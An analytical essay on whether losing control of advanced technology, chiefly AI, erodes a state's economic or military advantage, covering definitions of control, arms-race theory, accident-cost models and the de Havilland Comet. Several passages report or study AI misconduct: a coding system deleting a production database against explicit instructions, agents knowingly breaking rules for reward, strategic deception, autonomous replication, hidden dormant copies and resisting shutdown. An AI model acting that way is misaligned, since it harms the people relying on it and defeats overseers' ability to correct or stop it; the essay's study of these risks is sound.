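# Loss of control over advanced technology and national competitive advantage

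## What it means to control a technology and to have an advantage

States look to advanced technology for wealth and military strength, and the most powerful technologies are often hard to control. A reactor can escape its operators' control, and a computer worm can spread far past the network its makers targeted. Whether a state that cannot control such technologies loses economic or military ground to its rivals depends on what "control" and "advantage" mean. On one view it must lose ground, because a weapon that nobody can aim is not much use. On another, the cautious state falls behind, because it devotes resources to control that a reckless rival devotes to speed. Each view relies on a particular meaning of the two terms.

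Artificial intelligence (AI) is the main present case, and several of its terms need defining. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone with the hardware can run it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds skilled people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests the gap could be as large as the one between people and frogs or fieldmice. Definitions of AGI vary by author. The glossary in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at "all or almost all" cognitive tasks. People who agree about what AI can do may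 therefore disagree about whether AGI exists.

### Four kinds of control

"Loss of control" has no settled meaning outside AI either. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) examined how other safety-critical sectors use the phrase and found the usages too divergent to help define it for AI. In defence, it can mean an adversary taking over a nuclear weapon, the theft of information, a mishap in air combat or interference with command. In the nuclear sector, it covers both the runaway chain reaction at Chernobyl and a lost radioactive source. These differences matter for the study of rivalry, because a stolen secret and a runaway reactor leave the rival in very different positions.

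Four abilities need separate names. The cases in the right-hand column are hypothetical.

| Kind of control | What it consists of | A case in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Operational control | Those who run a technology can make it do what they intend, and can stop it | An army's drone attacks its own side |
| Government control of developers | A state can direct or restrain the private firms that build and run a technology | A firm refuses to let the army use its AI model |
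| Exclusivity | A state can keep rivals from obtaining or copying a technology | A rival steals the design of a weapon |
| Security of supply | A state can keep using a technology when a foreign supplier or government wants to stop it | A foreign government bans the sale of advanced chips to the country |

In the drone case, the state cannot make the drone follow orders, even though it may own the drone, the factory and every spare part. No firm has defied the state, no rival has a copy of the drone and no supplier has cut the state off. Ownership determines who may give the drone orders, but does not affect whether it carries them out.

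The firm's refusal is nearly the opposite case. The model does what its developer intends, and the developer could quickly switch it off, but the government has no way to make the developer cooperate. When a thief copies a weapon design, the owner can still aim and disarm the original weapon and has lost only exclusive possession of the design. An embargo also leaves the chips already in the country's data centres running. It does harm later, when those chips wear out or rivals move to a better generation.

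*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why these things separate so easily. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. In the case of the refusing firm, the firm has control of the model but the defence ministry does not. In the drone case, the army has lost control of a sortie but may well keep control of the war. The definition is deliberately wide, so the theft and the embargo would also count as losses of control if they kept the state from reaching its goals. This helps show what the four cases have in common, but it doesn't identify who gains from each.

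Operational control of a technology includes the ability to steer it and the ability to stop it, and either can fail without the other. For example, an army may always be able to ground a faulty drone but be unable to trust it in the air. Grounding the drone protects the army's own soldiers, but the army loses the use of the weapon, which may put it at a disadvantage against its rivals.

Operational control also differs from alignment. An AI system is aligned with a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a system robustly aligned with its developer stays controllable, but that a misaligned system may still be under control if the safeguards around it are strong enough. So even perfect alignment with a developer does not give a government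 control of the system if the government cannot direct the developer.

A remedy for one failure may do nothing for another, or may make it worse. A government that nationalises an AI firm gains authority over the firm's models but does not change how they behave. A developer that releases an open-weight model gives up exclusive control of it, but the release makes supply more secure for every foreign user who has downloaded a copy, because the developer can no longer switch that copy off. A spy who steals a model that its owners cannot steer acquires that fault along with the model's capabilities.

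### From a contained incident to an irreversible loss

Loss of control here means loss of operational control unless the text names another kind. It comes in degrees, and official definitions disagree about where it starts. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Stix and colleagues quote it, describes people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. In one incident, an AI coding system wiped an entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. This arguably counts as a loss of control under the European definition, but not under the stricter one, because people regained control without difficulty.

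Comparisons between states are better when they include the whole range of severity, starting with incidents that people contain, like the wiped database. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a warning method from intelligence agencies and sets out levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, signs of trouble appear only in research. At level 2, isolated incidents occur in systems already in use, and at level 3 the same pattern appears across different deployments. Level 4 brings widespread incidents and measurable harm, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work. For a state in competition, the step from level 2 to level 3 may matter a great deal, because a fault that recurs across a drone fleet gives commanders a reason to ground the whole fleet, while the damage from a single faulty drone is limited to that drone and whatever it hit.

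In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) divides the most severe losses of control into those that are extremely costly to reverse and those that are impossible to reverse. The most drastic responses listed include shutting down the power supply and accepting catastrophic collateral damage, so a state could regain control of an AI system but wreck much of its own economy in doing so. Gruetzemacher also distinguishes accidental losses, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to supervise, from adversarial ones, in which a system works against the people trying to contain it. An automatic cut-off may end an accidental loss, but an adversarial system may have left dormant copies of itself elsewhere, so containing it once may not be enough.

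Stix and colleagues tried to grade losses of control in monetary terms, based on severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They extracted 40 loss-of-control scenarios from 130 works, but only 12 were concrete enough to price. A "deviation" costs less than about $1.4 billion, a figure they adapted from a United States government threshold for events of national importance. "Bounded" loss of control is worse but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, with human extinction as the standard example. Because a single dollar figure represents both severity and persistence, the grading cannot distinguish a short disaster from a slow loss of equal cost. A state might recover from a short disaster before a rival could exploit it, while a slow loss would give the rival years to catch up.

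Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 empirical studies of AI properties that could lead to an irreversible loss of control, among them strategic deception and autonomous replication. They judged the case for such a loss "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence, not a probability. Most of the studies pointed towards danger, but none gave strong grounds for expecting its results to carry over from an artificial test to real use. The systems in the review also date from mid-2025 or earlier, which is old in this field. Rendall and colleagues, writing later, cite August 2026 reports of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Such incidents belong in the lower and middle part of the scale. The case for an irreversible loss still rests largely on theory, particularly the argument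 that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to acquire resources and resist being switched off.

People could irreversibly lose control of a machine even if it did not resist them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases in which people passively cede control, with no clear path to regaining it.

### Economic and military advantage

Competitive advantage is a state's economic or military position relative to its rivals. Economic advantage is reflected in output, productivity and share of world markets, while military advantage is a greater ability to deter or defeat an opponent. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. A state with any of these advantages is not necessarily safe. *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report on military technology from the Washington think tank CNAS,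 warned that superiority "is not synonymous with security".

A state makes an absolute gain when it becomes better off than it was, and a relative gain when it improves its position against another state. If its economy grows by 3 per cent while an equally large rival's grows by 6, it has made an absolute gain and a relative loss. Theorists of international relations have long disagreed about which kind of gain governments pursue. According to *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991), neoliberal institutionalists, who assume that states care mainly about absolute gains, see room for cooperation, while structural realists, who assume that states care largely about relative gains, expect conflict. A government's priorities can shift between the two, because it has more reason to worry about relative gains when a rival could use a lead to attack it than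 when the rival could only use the lead to increase its exports.

Competitive advantage is relative, so losing control of a technology reduces a state's advantage only if it harms the state more than it harms its rivals. Suppose state A is stronger than state B. If an accident reduces A's strength by *a* and B's by *b*, A's lead shrinks by *a* − *b*.

| What happens | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
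| No accident | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| An accident costs A 5 and B nothing | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| An accident costs each of them 50 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| An accident costs A 30 and B 20 | 70 | 70 | 0 |

The small accident in the second row reduces A's lead by the full 5, because the loss is private, meaning that it falls only on the state that lost control. The accident in the third row is ten times as bad for A, but the loss of 50 is shared with its rival, so both states end up far worse off and the gap between them is unchanged. Many accidents will be mixtures, like the one in the last row, where 20 of A's loss is shared and the remaining 10 is private. Only the private part narrows the gap. An accident can even increase A's lead, for example if the wind carries most of the fallout from A's reactor over B.

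The test compares A's strength after losing control with what it would have been had A kept control, not with what it would have been without the technology. If the technology added 20 to A's strength before an accident took away 5, A would still be 15 better off than if it had never adopted it. The claim that an uncontrolled technology gives no advantage is therefore a strong one, because it requires the harm A itself suffers from losing control to cancel the entire relative gain from having the technology.

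A lead can also be measured as a ratio instead of a difference. A starts out about 1.11 times as strong as B, and after the accident reduces each one's strength by 50, A is 1.25 times as strong. A's lead has grown by this measure, but that is little comfort because A has lost half its strength. A loss that falls on A alone reduces its lead by either measure.

A government that looked only at its lead would be indifferent between the first and third rows of the table. A state therefore cannot use the relative test alone to decide what it ought to want, and this problem grows with the size of the loss. Rendall and colleagues distinguish the danger that a rival wins the race to advanced AI from the danger that people lose control of the AI, which would make it a race "that all humanity could lose". If a rival wins, one state's loss is the other's gain, but a loss of control harms both. In the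 extreme case there may be no lead left to measure, because a superintelligence that escaped control might, they argue, itself take the dominant position that the states had been racing for.

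## How economic and military technology races differ

A technology "race" can mean an arms race, in which states compete for military strength, or an economic race, in which they compete for economic advantage by developing or adopting a technology sooner or more widely than others. AI belongs to both, so people can easily misapply conclusions about one to the other. A state that loses control of a technology needs to know which race it is in, because the same setback might leave it open to attack in an arms race but only slow its growth in an economic one.

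### What counts as an arms race

Scholars use "arms race" more narrowly than the press does. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which an arms race is abnormal, simultaneous growth in the military spending of two or more states, driven by their military rivalry and not by domestic causes. The states must have roughly comparable capabilities, and their foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other. Wallace treated growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year, after inflation, as normal. In an arms race, growth is above 10 per cent and may reach 20 or 25. A budget doubles in about 14 years at 5 per cent and in about three at 25 per cent. Other scholars set a different threshold or none, but most look for a rapid build-up beyond the usual level, like that of the British and German navies before the First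 World War.

In Scharre's view, the United States and China arguably met Wallace's conditions on rivalry and comparable strength, but military AI did not meet his condition on spending. Bloomberg Government estimated that the United States spent $5 billion on AI-related defence research in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of a defence budget of more than $700 billion. Wallace's thresholds apply to the growth of whole military budgets, not to one technology's share of them, and a small programme can grow very fast. This gap in the argument hardly matters, though, because doubling AI spending in a single year would have raised the defence budget by less than 1 per cent.

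He also objected to the word "arms". AI has more in common with electricity or the internal combustion engine than with weapons like missiles or tanks. Private companies were already doing most of the investing, and little of their money went into weapons, so counting it would make the race look bigger but less military.

The 2020 figures are out of date. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) asked Congress for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops drones and the software that coordinates them. That is about 240 times the $225.9 million the group received for 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The administration wants another $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, as MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift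 Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports. Most of this money falls under next-generation technology and autonomy, a category for which the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $102.5 billion. That is about 7 per cent of the total defence request, ten times the share in the 2020 estimate. The two shares don't measure quite the same thing, since the older one covers AI research while the newer one includes many drones.

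Congress has been much less keen. All but $1 billion of the drone group's money depends on a reconciliation bill, a separate budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. The House committee's regular defence bill gives the group $1 billion, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*, and the Senate committee's bill adds $3 billion. In December 2026 Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* appeared alongside a report that the reconciliation effort seemed to have hit a dead end. Even $1 billion would be more than four times what the group had in 2026, but it would be a tiny part of American military spending.

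The result of Wallace's test also depends on the reconciliation bill. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) describes an increase of about 42 per cent in the total defence budget, far above any threshold for an arms race. Without the $350 billion that the administration hopes to get through reconciliation, the increase would be roughly 8 per cent before inflation, below Wallace's threshold. Some of the requested growth also has domestic motives, which Wallace's definition excludes. The largest item in the reconciliation request is $113 billion for the defence industrial base, which the department presents partly as a way to revive American industry.

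An arms race also requires at least two countries to be racing. China raised its official defence budget by 7 per cent in 2026, to about $277 billion, according to AFP's *China raises defence budget by 7% for 2026* (2026). The official budget omits some military spending. In 2025 it was about $247 billion, while two research institutes put actual spending at $336 billion and $341 billion, according to CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*. But if the official budget understates spending by the same proportion every year, it still gives the right growth rate. China would meet Wallace's test only if the unpublished spending were growing much faster than the published budget.

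China's military spending on AI is harder to estimate. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. This looks more like wide experimentation than a crash programme, though the collection excludes classified requests.

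Companies are spending far more. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told senators in May 2026 that American AI laboratories would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars within a couple of years. So most of Scharre's conclusion still holds, but for a different reason. In 2020 military AI spending was too small to count as an arms race. By 2026 the US government had asked for enough money to start one, but Congress had so far balked, and China's published budget was growing at close to its usual rate.

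### Why military strength is relative

Two states can compete dangerously without an arms race in Wallace's sense. In a security dilemma, what one state does for its own safety makes another less safe and provokes a response. Robert Jervis's 1978 article "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" sets out the idea at length. A state might buy missiles because it fears attack. Its neighbour can't be sure what the missiles are for and buys its own, so both states have spent money and neither is safer than before.

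Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. With military AI, the two are often hard to tell apart. The Chinese requests that Probasco and colleagues collected include many for tools to detect American naval forces on and under the sea. China could use the same software to guard its coast or to sink a fleet far from it.

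Charles Glaser, another theorist of the security dilemma, points out that making a rival less secure may deter it from attacking. But it can be a mistake if the rival's response cancels the gain or changes warfare for the worse. Scharre gives the example of poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed it partly out of fear of French research, and soldiers on both sides suffered without either army gaining a significant advantage.

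He worries that AI could have a similar effect on the speed of war. If one army lets machines make decisions faster than people can, its opponent may feel forced to do the same, even if the machines decide badly. Both would then have given up some operational control without gaining a lead. This resembles an arms race in biology, where predator and prey both evolve to run faster but the chases end much as they did before. Such a race can happen without abnormal growth in military budgets, so a government that watched only spending could miss it.

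Prosperity, unlike military power, mostly doesn't depend on how a country compares with its rivals. If two rival armies both double in strength, the balance between them stays the same, whereas if two economies both double their output per worker, people in both countries become about twice as rich. Each country may also gain from the other's growth, because a richer neighbour buys more exports and invents more things worth importing.

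One country's economic gain does sometimes come at another's expense. Two countries can't both have the largest share of the aircraft market, and they may bid against each other for scarce minerals or skilled engineers. Companies face this kind of rivalry all the time. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from a Cambridge University policy institute, suggests that this is one reason people still describe AI as an arms race. The leading American and Chinese firms are competing for market share in something close to a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and people mistakenly assume that the two countries are in the same kind of contest.

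### Whether countries compete economically

Economists were debating national competitive advantage well before AI, when many Americans feared that Japan would overtake them. Michael Porter's *The Competitive Advantage of Nations* (1990) gives four reasons why firms from one country so often lead the world in a particular industry: the country's skills and infrastructure, demanding customers at home, strong suppliers nearby, and fierce competition between domestic firms. On this account, a government can help its firms succeed abroad, but often by making business harder for them at home, for example by blocking mergers with domestic rivals.

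Paul Krugman attacked the habit of talking about national competitiveness in "Competitiveness: A Dangerous Obsession" (1994). He argued that a country, unlike a company, doesn't go out of business if it can't compete. Coca-Cola's success comes largely at Pepsi's expense, since it sells almost nothing to Pepsi's workers. But the United States and Japan sold a great deal to each other's people, so one country's success need not come largely at the other's expense.

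Krugman also tested whether foreign competition was holding back American living standards. If it were, the purchasing power of what Americans produced should have grown more slowly than production itself, because their exports would buy fewer imports. Growth in purchasing power per hour worked fell from 1.87 per cent a year between 1959 and 1973 to 0.65 per cent between 1973 and 1990. But growth in output per hour fell almost as much, from 1.85 to 0.73 per cent. About nine-tenths of the slowdown therefore came from weak productivity growth at home, which would have hurt Americans whether or not they faced competition from Japan.

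Porter and Krugman disagree less than their titles suggest, since both held that productivity is the only meaningful measure of a nation's competitiveness. They differ more over whether it matters which industries a country leads in. A critic of Krugman could reasonably argue that a few industries pay unusually high wages or produce knowledge that benefits the rest of the economy, so losing them to a rival could reduce productivity at home. How often this happens is an empirical question, and Krugman thought governments were bad at picking such industries.

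Krugman's argument is strong on living standards, but it doesn't settle the question of power. He conceded that countries always compete for status and power, and that a country that grows faster will rise in rank. Suppose state A has an economy of 100, state B has an economy of 50, and each spends 3 per cent of its economy on its armed forces, so A spends 3 and B spends 1.5. If B's economy then doubles while A's stays the same, B also spends 3. People in A are no poorer, but A is less secure because it has lost its lead in military spending.

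Much historical evidence supports this reply. Scharre cites figures from the historian Paul Kennedy showing that Europe had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing in 1790, less than China's third. By 1900 Europe had 62 per cent and China 6. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land. However, turning this wealth into military power took generations and depended on governments choosing to spend it on armies and navies. A state that falls behind economically usually has years to respond before it suffers militarily.

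Civilian industry can also strengthen an army more directly than through the taxes it pays. According to Probasco and colleagues, China's state-owned defence firms have struggled to develop AI, so the army increasingly looks to commercial companies. An army has more suppliers to choose from if its country's commercial firms are good at AI.

### Invention and diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country's long-run economic strength depends more on diffusion, the spread of a technology through its economy, than on being first to invent it. His claim is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which many industries can use and which keep improving as they spread. Ding rejects an older theory that a country rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries, because he thinks those industries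 are too small a part of the economy to decide the outcome. In his view, it matters more whether thousands of ordinary firms learn to use the new technology, and that requires a large supply of competent engineers, not only a few brilliant ones.

One of Ding's cases is the Japanese challenge that worried Porter's and Krugman's readers. By the 1980s Japanese firms had overtaken American ones in consumer electronics and memory chips. On the older theory, Japan should then have become the leading economy. Ding argues that it didn't because computers spread more widely through American industry, helped by universities that trained far more software engineers and computer scientists.

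It is hard to be sure that diffusion explains why Japan did not catch up. Its property and share prices collapsed at the start of the 1990s, its banks spent years weighed down by bad loans, and its workforce aged. Any of these could have stopped Japan catching up even if every Japanese firm had computerised. Ding compares several industrial revolutions, which helps, but that is still only a few cases. The theory might also fit AI less well than earlier technologies. Unlike the dynamo, AI that does research might improve itself and help firms adopt it, so the first to invent it could also be the first to diffuse it.

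So far there is little evidence for such a shortcut. The Bennett School essay notes that electricity took decades to measurably raise productivity, and it argues that AI will need many complementary investments too. In a later work Ding describes a sprint to invent advanced AI followed by a marathon to put it to use. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, adds that competitors bear the harm from AI accidents throughout the marathon, so net benefit over time decides the winner.

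American and Chinese AI policies emphasise different goals. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, compares AI to the space race, in which the goal was to be first. A month later China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued guidelines for AI Plus, a programme to use AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The guidelines set targets of more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

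These percentages refer to the uptake of "new-generation intelligent terminals, intelligent agents and other applications", not to the share of firms using AI or the share of work AI does. Intelligent terminals include phones and computers with AI built in, and the guidelines don't say whether to count people, firms or devices. If most Chinese consumers replaced their phones with newer ones, the country could move a long way towards 90 per cent without any factory changing how it works. That would be a much weaker kind of diffusion than the one in Ding's theory, which depends on firms reorganising production.

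The two countries' approaches also differ less than the slogans suggest. The American plan includes measures to speed adoption, and Chinese firms compete at the frontier. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) describes Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as almost matching its leading American rivals.

### Five AI races

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of RAND think that a single race is the wrong picture. In their account the United States and China are in at least five, which Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, set out for readers in Washington. Joel Predd, also of RAND, has drawn the same distinctions, and Jackson combines the two versions into one list:

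1. a race to develop the most advanced AI, up to AGI;
2. a race to put AI to use in the armed forces and intelligence services;
3. a race to adopt AI throughout the national economy;
4. a race to shape the global AI ecosystem, meaning whose chips, models and standards the rest of the world uses;
5. an effort to avoid a race to the bottom on safety that ends in a large-scale disaster.

Countries can race to invent a technology, to use it in their armed forces, to use it in their economies, and to sell it abroad. The second is a military race. The third is economic in Krugman's sense, because both countries can do well at once. The race to sell abroad is also economic, but it is closer to competition between companies, since a foreign government that builds its data centres around one country's technology is less likely to buy the other's. The other three races depend on invention, but a state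 that leads in invention can still trail in military or economic use if its army or firms are slow to adopt what its laboratories produce.

The fifth is an unusual race because a disaster large enough to cross borders would harm both sides, and neither would win.

### Comparing the two kinds of race

Neither kind of race necessarily has a finish line. A Lawfare article on AI policy points out that the space race had one, because everyone could see who put a flag on the Moon. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, prefers to speak of winning the AI future rather than the AI race, because there will be no moment when a winner is declared. A military race could still end abruptly, in a war or when one side gains a decisive strategic advantage. An economic race has no obvious equivalent, since a country that is second to adopt a technology such as electricity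 still benefits from it.

Secrecy matters more to an army than to an economy. A commander who knows how a rival's drones choose their targets can learn to fool them. Firms also have secrets to protect, but a general-purpose technology raises national productivity by spreading, and secrecy slows this. China's emphasis on open models makes sense from this point of view, even though foreigners can use them too.

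Rivals in both races can copy a model quickly. Michael complained to the senators that Chinese firms were copying American models for a fraction of the price through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. China's government calls such accusations unfounded. Michael put the American lead at six to twelve months. But copying a model doesn't supply the engineers, retrained staff or reorganised factories needed to get much out of it, and an army that copies one still has to build the drones and train its soldiers to trust them.

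Economic accidents are also harder to confine to one country than military ones. When the American military was developing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, schedule pressure led the programme to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. That effect caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. Only the United States was harmed. The programme survived, but a rival could only have gained from the delay. In contrast, about two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods consists of components, according to the Bennett School essay, so a failure that stops factories in one country will soon leave factories elsewhere short of parts.

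| | Economic race | Military race |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | Higher productivity and incomes, and some market share | A greater ability to deter or defeat rivals |
| Finish line | None; gains build up with use | Usually none, but a war or a decisive strategic advantage could end it |
| What the loser gets | Often a smaller or later gain | Less security, even if its own forces have improved |
| Value of secrecy | Mixed: it protects profits but slows diffusion | High, though a state must show some strength to deter |
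| Speed of imitation | Quick for models, slow for skills and reorganisation | Quick for models, slower for production and training |
| Effect of an accident | Trade passes part of the cost to rivals | The cost is mostly private, unless the accident starts a war |

Advanced AI chips are hard to place in this table because they belong in both columns. A processor that runs a bank's customer service can also help an army analyse satellite images. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon wants its own chips for new data centres. It would be buying much the same kind of hardware as the technology companies. In China, at least seven university laboratories that support the armed forces have tried to obtain advanced chips from the American company Nvidia, according to The Straits Times.

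Suppose selling a batch of chips makes the United States better off by 2 and China by 4. The sale is good in the economic race because both countries gain, but it may be bad in the military race if enough of China's gain goes to its army. The seller can't easily predict how much will, because a buyer may use the same chips differently next year.

American policy treats AI as both a military and an economic race. The government has restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China since 2022 for national security reasons. Yet in May 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, defended chip exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia by citing the need to win the AI race, according to Kahl and Mitre's Foreign Affairs article *The Real AI Race*. The two policies are compatible if the first is about the military race with China and the second is about whose technology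 the rest of the world uses. The distinction between economic and military races therefore applies better to who buys the chips and what they use them for than to the chips themselves.

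## How loss of control affects economic advantage

Accidents reduce what a country gains from a technology that is hard to control. For this reason, Jackson expects in his RAND paper that net benefit over time will decide the AI race. The first country to develop advanced AI gets a head start, but a country that develops it later and manages accidents better keeps more of its benefit each year and may eventually overtake the leader.

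Jackson expects even careful operators to have accidents, based on the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that combine two features. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts can fail in combinations their designers never imagined, as when one fault starts a fire and another silences the alarm. The second is tight coupling, which means that processes run fast and are hard to stop, so a failure spreads before anyone understands it. A university is complex but has plenty of slack, so its mishaps rarely spread. Adding safety devices helps less than one might expect, because each new device can also fail in an unexpected combination. Jackson thinks AI agents, programs that take actions on their own, will make power grids and business networks that already have both features faster and less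 predictable.

Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how a system is built, though he thought they were rare. His theory is therefore a reason to expect AI accidents, but not to expect that they will cost a large share of what AI earns.

### Four scenarios and a slower rival

Jackson leaves the size of the costs open. He describes four hypothetical futures for the world as a whole, all with large benefits from AI, and compares accidents to fires.

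| Scenario | Accidents | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Small fires | Occasional, cheap and mostly confined to one firm | Large benefit |
| 2. Bigger or more frequent fires | Sustained disruption, some of it spreading to other firms or countries | Small benefit |
| 3. Wildfire | Frequent major disruption across industries and perhaps borders | Small loss |
| 4. Firestorm | Near-catastrophic damage, with countries repeatedly suffering from each other's accidents | Large loss |

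He places present experience in or near the first scenario, because AI incidents have so far cost fairly little and have mostly hurt whoever caused them. For comparison, in 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike, which didn't involve AI, crashed Windows computers around the world. It cost American firms an estimated $5 billion or more, and about $13 billion was lost worldwide. The American loss was less than 0.02 per cent of the country's annual output, so it would take a great many such accidents to reach the third scenario.

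To illustrate the two middle scenarios, Jackson imagines a runner-up that adopts advanced AI later than the winner but has 5 per cent lower accident costs. In the second scenario, the runner-up eventually overtakes the winner. In the third, the winner's losses grow while the runner-up gains a tiny surplus. The figures are hypothetical, and for simplicity he assumes that neither country's costs change over time.

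The leader's advantage depends heavily on the cost of accidents, as a hypothetical example shows (the numbers are not Jackson's). Suppose AI brings the leader benefits of 100 a year and accidents cost it 90, for a net gain of 10. The follower starts three years later with the same benefits but accident costs of 85.5, for a net gain of 14.5. By then the leader is 30 ahead. The follower closes the gap by 4.5 a year, so their totals are equal about 9.7 years after the leader started.

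Now suppose accidents cost the leader only 20 a year and the follower 19. The leader gains 80 a year and is 240 ahead when the follower starts. The follower then closes the gap by 1 a year, so it doesn't catch up until 243 years after the leader started.

In general, if *B* is the annual benefit, *C* the leader's annual accident cost, *s* the proportion of that cost the follower avoids and *d* the delay in years, the totals meet after

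*d* + *d*(*B* − *C*) / *sC* years.

A 5 per cent saving therefore matters much only when accidents consume most of the benefit. When accidents cost little, the follower needs a much larger safety advantage. Even if its accident costs were half the leader's, at 10 rather than 20, it would take 27 years to catch up.

Precautions can also reduce AI's benefits. Jackson recommends limiting how fast agents can act and keeping manual systems as a fallback, but concedes that some of AI's most valuable uses depend on speed and tight coupling. In the first example, if precautions reduced the follower's benefits from 100 to 95.5, it would be left with 10 a year, the same as the leader, and would never catch up.

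Accidents that cross borders weaken the follower's position too. If the leader's accidents cost the follower 5 a year during the three years before it has its own AI, it needs 13 years to catch up instead of 9.7. If these losses continue at the same rate once it has AI, its net benefit falls to 9.5 and it drops further behind every year. Jackson accepts that the follower may start with losses of this kind, which is one reason he wants countries to protect themselves against others' AI accidents as well as their own.

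### If the gains compound

So far the example has added each year's gain to the last. A country could instead earn a return on its gains by investing them in factories, research or better AI. If both countries earned 10 per cent a year on what they had accumulated, the follower in the high-cost case would need about 17 years to catch up. If they earned more than about 13 per cent, it would never catch up, because in three years the leader's annual gain of 10 would grow to more than the follower's annual gain of 14.5. In the low-cost case, any return above about 0.4 per cent a year would keep the leader ahead for good.

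Experience can produce a similar effect. *Breakthrough innovations in aircraft and the intellectual property system, 1900-1975* (Mowery, 2015) reports that doubling the number of aircraft built to one design reduces the cost of each by as much as 20 per cent. At that rate, a firm that has built eight times as many as its rival can build the next one for about half the cost.

But latecomers may share in the improvement. Suppose the annual net benefit from AI grows by 10 per cent a year for everyone, so that the follower starts with technology three years better than the leader started with. In the high-cost case, the follower then overtakes the leader after about 7.6 years, sooner than with no growth. The result depends on whether progress stays with the leader or spreads. A Lawfare article argues that AI products have few network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people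 use it. Such effects commonly help a pioneer keep its market, so having few of them helps the follower. The leader would benefit instead if owning AI made it much better at developing the next AI.

### The de Havilland Comet

Civil aviation has a well-known case of a pioneer losing its lead after accidents. In May 1952, the British-built de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner in commercial service. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, the Comet cut the journey from London to Johannesburg from 36 hours to 23, and nobody expected an American jetliner to carry passengers before 1957. Duncan Sandys, the minister of supply, told Winston Churchill that Britain's future as a great nation might depend considerably on selling the Comet.

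A de Havilland Comet airliner crashed in a thunderstorm near Calcutta in May 1953, a year to the day after the model's first passenger flight (FAA, *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*). Investigators blamed the weather and the handling of the controls. In January 1954 another Comet broke up over the Mediterranean, killing all 35 people on board. The state airline, BOAC, suspended its Comet services the next day (RAF Museum, *British Civil Aviation in 1954*). It resumed them in March, before anyone had found the cause. Two weeks later a third Comet broke up, killing 21 people, and Britain grounded the fleet.

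Engineers then put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly pressurised it to simulate climbs and descents. It burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Repeated pressurisation had caused metal fatigue, in which small cracks grow until the metal tears. Until de Havilland understood this, it could safely control the Comet only by keeping it on the ground.

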